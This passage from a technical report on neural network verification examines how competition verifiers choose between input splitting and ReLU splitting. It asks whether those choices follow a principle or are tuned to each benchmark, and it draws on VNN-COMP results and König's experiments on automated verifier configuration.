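The instances can also change from year to year. In TLL Verify Bench, the property held for 15 instances and had counterexamples for 17 in 2025, compared with 20 and 12 in 2026. nnenum's drop from 18 to 14 solved instances may therefore be partly due to harder instances. The organisers also replaced the 2023 version of cGAN with a new one, on which nnenum solved 1 instance instead of 17.

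VeriNet's 2021 results are another reason to be cautious about attributing a tool's performance to its split type. Although its description mentions only node splits, VeriNet scored between 82% and 97% of the best tool's points on every scored benchmark. Its highest percentage was on ACAS Xu, where node splitting should do worst according to the usual advice. On that year's version of NN4Sys, which had a single input, VeriNet solved 71 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 75.

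### Experiments that change only the split type

The fairest test would run one verifier twice on the same instances and change only whether it splits inputs or ReLUs. For ACAS Xu, the closest published tests are the Marabou experiments and the matched pair of methods in Bunel and colleagues' study. The two split types differed only slightly in both.

Neither the competition reports nor the tool papers discussed so far include such a test for the other seven benchmarks in the tables above. The comparison of α,β-CROWN's competition and default configurations covered several of these benchmarks, but the two configurations differed in many settings.

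The ReluSplitter benchmark could help test whether the speed of input splitting depends mainly on the inputs. ReluSplitter takes an existing network and property and rewrites the network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The inputs, their ranges and the correct answer stay the same. If so, the rewriting should slow input splitting less than it slows ReLU splitting, although the extra unstable ReLUs also loosen the bounds that input splitting uses.

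ReluSplitter draws its instances from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, and the 2026 set includes the original networks for comparison. So far, the result tables give only totals across all four sources. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94. In 2025, nnenum solved 24 of 220, compared with 171 for α,β-CROWN. Testing the effect of split type would require separating the ACAS Xu instances and running both kinds of splitting in the same tool, on the original and rewritten networks.

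## Are the choices principled or tuned to each benchmark?

They are some of each. α,β-CROWN's developers set the split type by hand for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT, Marabou and CORA build the choice into the program. A principled way of choosing should pass four tests:

1. Measurable features: the choice follows from something a program can measure on the instance, such as the number of inputs or the gain from a trial split.
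2. Transfer: the rule works on a benchmark that its developers have never seen, without new settings.
3. Invariance: the choice stays the same if someone rewrites the problem without changing what has to be proved, for example by giving a distance in kilometres instead of metres.
4. Controlled comparison: the chosen type does better than the other when one verifier runs both on the same instances and nothing else changes.

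The table applies these tests to the competition tools that can use both types of splitting, or may be able to. One of these tools is MN-BaB, a verifier built by Ferrari and colleagues that finished second in 2022. Their paper describes only ReLU splits, but *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) lists input splitting among MN-BaB's modes.

| Tool | Measurable features | Transfer | Invariance | Controlled comparison |
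|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | no, a person sets the type | no, unless the default suits | yes for the type, no for which input it cuts | not known |
| OVAL | yes, number of inputs | not known | rescaling yes, extra inputs no | not known |
| PyRAT | partly, "smaller" networks and problems | not known | rescaling yes, extra inputs not known | not known |
| NeuralSAT | yes, number of inputs | yes, according to its developers | rescaling yes, extra inputs no | not known |
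| Marabou | yes, ten inputs or fewer | yes, as a default | rescaling yes, extra inputs no | yes, but only narrowly on ACAS Xu |
| Venus (2020) | yes, share of stable ReLUs | no, two settings for each family of networks | yes | input cuts slowed it slightly on MNIST; not known for ACAS Xu |
| CORA | yes, estimated effect on the output | not known | yes | not known |
| MN-BaB | not known | not known | not known | not known |
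| Vibecheck | not known | not known | not known | not known |

Marabou comes closest to passing all four, but it counts inputs without checking whether they matter. If someone added six inputs with zero weights to an ACAS Xu network and let them vary, the network would compute the same function and the property would be just as hard to prove. However, the network would now have 11 inputs, so Marabou's default rule would switch from input splitting to ReLU splitting. Venus would ignore the extra inputs because a trial cut on them makes no ReLU stable, and CORA would ignore them because their gradient is zero.

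The last column is mostly empty, although the missing experiment would be cheap. The time limits of all the 2026 instances add up to 147.5 hours, according to Ladner and colleagues, so a team could run its tool on every instance once with each split type in at most 295 hours, plus start-up time. That would cost about $900 at the 2022 price of the competition's cloud machines, roughly three dollars an hour.

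### What the competition allows

Kaulen and colleagues explain that teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. The teams already know the benchmarks by then, however. In 2026, proposers submitted benchmarks from April to June, and teams submitted their tools by mid-July.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that in 2021 the organisers encouraged benchmark proposers to supply scripts that generate new random instances, so that teams could not tune too closely to the published ones. In 2022, the organisers made random instances compulsory. Teams could still tune their tools for each benchmark in both years, and by 2022 some were in practice tuning for each network, using statistics about it.

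Hidden instances stop a team from working out the answers in advance or choosing settings for a particular test image. They do much less to discourage tuning of the split type, which is a single setting with two values. The practice and test instances come from the same source, so a team that tries both split types on the practice instances will usually learn which is better on the test instances. Since 2022, teams have also been able to test their tools on the competition's machines as often as they like, and the organisers' sponsor covered the cost that year.

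Hidden instances don't prevent tuning on ACAS Xu. The benchmark always uses the same 186 instances, so a team can tune on exactly the ones that will be scored.

Because teams may tune their tools for each network, it is also hard to distinguish tuning from a rule. A team could write a start-up script that counts the inputs and turns on input splitting if there are ten or fewer. The script would count as a setting under the competition's rules, but it would base the choice on a measurable feature, just as Marabou's built-in default does.

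Brix and colleagues give arguments for and against tuning tools for each benchmark. Tuning lets teams show the best their tools can do. But many of the most successful tools combine several modes with many interacting parameters, and someone who doesn't know a tool well may struggle to configure it for a new problem. Tuning also makes progress hard to measure, because a tool optimised for one year's benchmarks may do badly on another year's for reasons unrelated to its methods.

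Brix and colleagues suggest restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks, which would push developers to write tools that choose their own settings. One way to enforce this is to generate random networks as well as random properties. Teams could then still prepare settings for a type of problem, but not for a particular network. They also suggest a separate category for programs that pick a method from several verifiers, but note that such a program would have to offer enough beyond the individual entries, many of which already combine strategies.

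The 2026 rules did not adopt these restrictions. Ladner and colleagues still list "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future competitions.

### Settings made for one benchmark

NNV's developers say in both the 2025 and 2026 reports that they "tailor the solver approach depending on the benchmark at hand". Their tool first tests a fixed number of sample inputs for a counterexample, then tries a loose approximation, a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. The developers choose where to start in this sequence for each benchmark, based on the size of the network and its input, among other things. They therefore tune the bounding method to the benchmark, but their description doesn't mention a choice between input and ReLU splits.

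PyRAT's 2026 description no longer mentions choosing a mode by benchmark, as the 2025 one did, but that doesn't show whether the practice stopped.

CAISAR provides an example from outside the competition. The configuration that Alberti updated contains these entries:

| Tool | General entry | Entry for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | no configuration file | the ACAS Xu file, which turns on input splitting |
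| PyRAT | no splitting option | splitting on, zonotopes only, splits scored by coefficients |
| Marabou | Split-and-Conquer mode | none |
| nnenum | no options | none |

PyRAT has another entry, for properties in the competition's file format, that turns splitting on and adds a second kind of bound. The entries date from version 1.1, and newer versions may make more of these choices automatically.

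The special entries are labelled "ACAS", after the benchmark. Without a label such as "few inputs" to describe where the settings might work, someone with a different five-input controller has to guess that the ACAS entry is the better one to try. Marabou needs only one entry because its Split-and-Conquer mode can choose the split type automatically.

α,β-CROWN's ACAS Xu file goes well beyond turning on input splitting. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the default values that apply when MATLAB users run the tool, and at least 13 of the file's settings differ from them. For example, the file raises the number of subproblems in a batch from 64 to 1,000 and the number of starting points in the search for counterexamples from 64 to 10,000.

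### How units can change the search

Using competition settings elsewhere can require rescaling the networks and inputs, as in MathWorks' ACAS Xu example. α,β-CROWN's published settings are meant for the competition's scaled networks, while MathWorks' networks take distances, angles and speeds in ordinary units.

The rescaling replaces each input x with

x′ = (x − m)/s,

where m is a fixed centre and s a fixed scale. The scales are 60,261 for the distance, 2π for each of the two angles, and 1,100 and 1,200 for the two speeds. To compensate, MathWorks multiplies each first-layer weight by the s of its input and adjusts the biases. It also divides the outputs by about 374, which doesn't change which advisory has the lowest value.

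Rescaling an input doesn't make the proof for any given box harder or easier. It multiplies the input's weight w by s and divides its width d by s, so the input's contribution |w|d to the range of a first-layer neuron stays the same. Every ReLU therefore keeps the same range, and the linear bounds are equally tight, apart from rounding errors.

The longest side of the box does change, and the ACAS Xu file has the tool start by cutting that side. If a box's widths equal the five scales, every side has width 1 in the competition's units, so the tool cuts each input once in its first five cuts, which gives 32 boxes.

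In the original units, the sides are 60,261 for the distance, 6.28 for each angle, and 1,100 and 1,200 for the speeds. The tool won't cut an angle until every other side is shorter than 6.28, which takes 14 cuts of the distance and 8 of each speed, or 30 in all. If it proves nothing along the way, it will have created 2³⁰ boxes, about a billion, before it cuts either angle. On a property where the angles matter most, the search would almost certainly time out.

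Both runs use input splitting, so the failure comes from the rule for choosing which input to split. But an engineer who saw input splitting fail on the unscaled networks might be misled into concluding that ReLU splitting suits those networks better.

The simple BaBSB score, |a|d, is safer because the coefficient a and the width d change in opposite directions when an input's units change. The file's threshold of 0.01 for coefficients weakens this protection, because coefficients depend on the units of both the inputs and the outputs. Applied to the unscaled network, the same threshold would be equivalent to 1.6 for the distance and 0.00017 for the angles in the competition's units, so the tool would tend to overrate the distance even after switching to |a|d.

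### Tools that claim to need no tuning

NeuralSAT's developers say that it runs on the competition's wide range of benchmarks without parameter tuning. It finished second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, so a tool can do well without separate settings for each benchmark. In the earlier comparison on benchmarks from 2024, it performed almost as well as α,β-CROWN with its competition settings.

"No tuning" here means that the user doesn't have to tune anything. The developers still had to choose the number of inputs at which the program switches from input splitting to neuron splitting, and they did so with several years of VNN-COMP benchmarks available to them. A rule inside the program can fit known benchmarks as closely as a configuration file does, and the difference between the two appears only on new benchmarks.

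The 2026 results come close to such a test, because the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If the 2026 listing is correct and not left over from 2025, the developers could not have adapted the program to benchmarks new in 2026. On the new versions of cGAN and ReluSplitter, NeuralSAT solved most instances, though fewer than α,β-CROWN did. The rule seems to transfer reasonably well, with some loss, but both benchmarks resemble earlier ones, and the two tools differ in far more than their settings.

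NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth is weak evidence against its approach. Vibecheck, which finished second, was new in 2026, and PyRAT had moved to a machine with a GPU. The organisers also counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN, and incorrect answers carry a heavy penalty. NeuralSAT still finished only 88 points behind PyRAT after rescaling and proved more properties, 1,639 against 1,586.

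Agate splits inputs on every benchmark, whether the network has 2 inputs or thousands, so its choice needs no adjustment but also doesn't depend on the problem. Its developer reports that the only benchmark-specific tuning was using smaller batches for large networks.

### Is tuning unfair?

Real users also know their problem in detail. An engineer who has to verify an aircraft controller knows that it has five inputs. The engineer may need to check hundreds of properties and can spend an afternoon trying both split types first. If the proofs then take days, as some of the drone problems did, the trial adds little to the total time. From this point of view, a competition that banned settings would measure something that few serious users need.

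König accepts part of this argument. The competition shows how well a tool can perform when its developers configure it, while König's own experiments show how it performs with default settings, and König considers both views valid. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, so tuning them takes expertise and computing time that many users don't have.

CAISAR and MathWorks are evidence for both answers. They chose settings for a problem they understood, but they took the α,β-CROWN settings from that team's competition file. Users can reuse a competition file's settings for a well-known benchmark. For a new network, they would need to know which settings follow from the number of inputs and which suit only ACAS Xu, and the file doesn't separate the two.

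Users may need only a simple rule to choose the split type. In the eight benchmarks from Zhou and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN's team chose by hand to split inputs on networks with up to 308 inputs and neurons on networks with 3,072 or more. A rule with any threshold between those two numbers would reproduce all eight choices. Marabou's rule would instead split ReLUs on the NN4Sys instances with more than ten inputs, and no published test shows which choice is right for those instances.

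### Letting a program choose the settings

König tested whether a program could find better settings than the defaults for Venus and MIPVerify, two verifiers that rely on the MILP solver Gurobi. MIPVerify turns the whole problem into a single MILP. König chose 62 of Gurobi's parameters and let SMAC, a program for tuning algorithms, search for good values. SMAC runs the solver with some settings, fits a statistical model that predicts performance from the settings, and uses the model to decide what to try next.

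No single set of solver settings improved average performance much. One set made the solver 500 times faster on one instance but caused it to time out on another that it could solve with the default settings. König therefore used a second program, Hydra, to build a portfolio of several versions of the solver that run in parallel until one finishes.

Hydra searches for settings that complement those already in its portfolio. Suppose the portfolio solves instance A in 10 seconds and instance B in 1,000, while a new candidate takes 500 seconds on A and 20 on B. Hydra scores the candidate as 10 and 20, because the portfolio already solves A in 10 seconds. Hydra ran for four rounds, each with two 24-hour SMAC runs, so the search took 192 hours plus time for validation.

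| Problems | Verifier | CPU time fell by a factor of | Timeouts fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier trained to be robust | MIPVerify | 4.7 | 1.42 |
| MNIST classifier trained to be robust | Venus | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| Standard MNIST classifier | MIPVerify | 1.61 | 1.14 |
| Standard MNIST classifier | Venus | 7.26 | 2.81 |
| ACAS Xu | Venus | 2.97 | not stated |

CPU time is summed across all processor cores, so these gains don't come simply from using more cores. The MNIST averages cover only instances that at least one compared method solved.

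The search tuned 62 parameters, all of them Gurobi's. It did not tune the split type or the two settings that decide when Venus stops splitting inputs. If solver settings alone can make Venus three times faster on ACAS Xu, then a similar gap in this report between two tools that split differently is weak evidence about which kind of split is faster.

A verifier could also avoid choosing a split type by running a portfolio, in which an input-splitting search and a ReLU-splitting search run side by side, each on half the hardware, until either finishes. If halving the hardware doubles the time, this takes twice as long as the better type alone, but it needs no threshold for choosing between them. Under the 2026 scoring rules, which don't reward speed, the delay often wouldn't lower the score. On ACAS Xu, for example, α,β-CROWN finishes nearly all its proofs well within the time limit.

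### Do verifiers solve different instances?

Portfolios help only if their members succeed on different problems. König measured this with eight verifiers and 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. For each network, the verifiers checked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.012 could alter the classification of any of 100 images, one image at a time. All verifiers used their default settings and had an hour per check.

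The table shows how the five verifiers that ran on a single processor core performed on the 2,500 MNIST and 2,500 CIFAR-10 properties of networks with only ReLU activations. "Alone" counts the properties that only that verifier solved among the five.

| Verifier | Splits | MNIST solved | Alone | CIFAR-10 solved | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | inputs | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou | ReLUs | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
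| Neurify | ReLUs | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| nnenum | ReLUs | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet | ReLUs | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |

BaBSB solved the fewest MNIST properties, which is consistent with the usual advice about input splitting on networks with 784 inputs. But it solved 23 that all four ReLU splitters missed. Input splitting may not have been the better choice on those 23, because many failures had other causes. nnenum often ran out of its 3 GB of memory, and Neurify could not read some of the networks' input formats. The three GPU verifiers in the study also solved all 23 between them, even when König cut their time limit to about 77 seconds to allow for the higher price of GPUs.

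The ReLU splitters also differ from one another. Running VeriNet and Neurify for half an hour each solved 963 of the CIFAR-10 properties, while running Neurify alone for an hour solved 915. So one verifier often solves instances that another doesn't, even when both split the same way.

Default settings also produced a different order among the GPU verifiers. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, BaDNB, which is part of OVAL, solved 2,332 of 2,500 properties, and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. BaDNB solved 250 properties that the other two GPU verifiers missed, and α,β-CROWN solved 7 that the other two missed. When König analysed the VNN-COMP 2022 results in the same way, α,β-CROWN was the only GPU tool that solved anything the other GPU tools missed, in each of the three network categories.

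König thinks the main reason for this difference is the variety of networks, since the competition used 17 for this kind of property and the study used 79. Errors also worsened α,β-CROWN's results in the study. Tuning is another possible cause, because α,β-CROWN had settings for each benchmark in the competition but not in the study. In the final chapter, König suggests that settings tailored to the benchmarks may also explain why the verifiers showed little variety in a later experiment. The 79-network study can't show how default settings affect the choice of split type for networks with few inputs, because all its networks have hundreds or thousands.

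König left the tuning of α,β-CROWN's settings to future work, and named the bounding method as one of the choices to automate. Kaulen and Hoos addressed this tuning in *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026). Ladner and colleagues cite that paper on the complexity of configuring modern verifiers, but they don't give its results or say whether the tuned settings included the split type.

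### How far a tool gets without any of these choices

That complexity is one reason Kaulen entered SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits. It is meant to show what someone without expert knowledge or much computing power can verify, and to reveal cases where a more advanced tool is badly configured. It ran on a machine without a GPU and finished ninth of 13.

In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved 544 properties, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Some of that gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no results, and some from α,β-CROWN's better bounds and faster hardware. But the choice of split type can matter far more for proofs than for counterexamples, because a tool can find most counterexamples before it splits anything.
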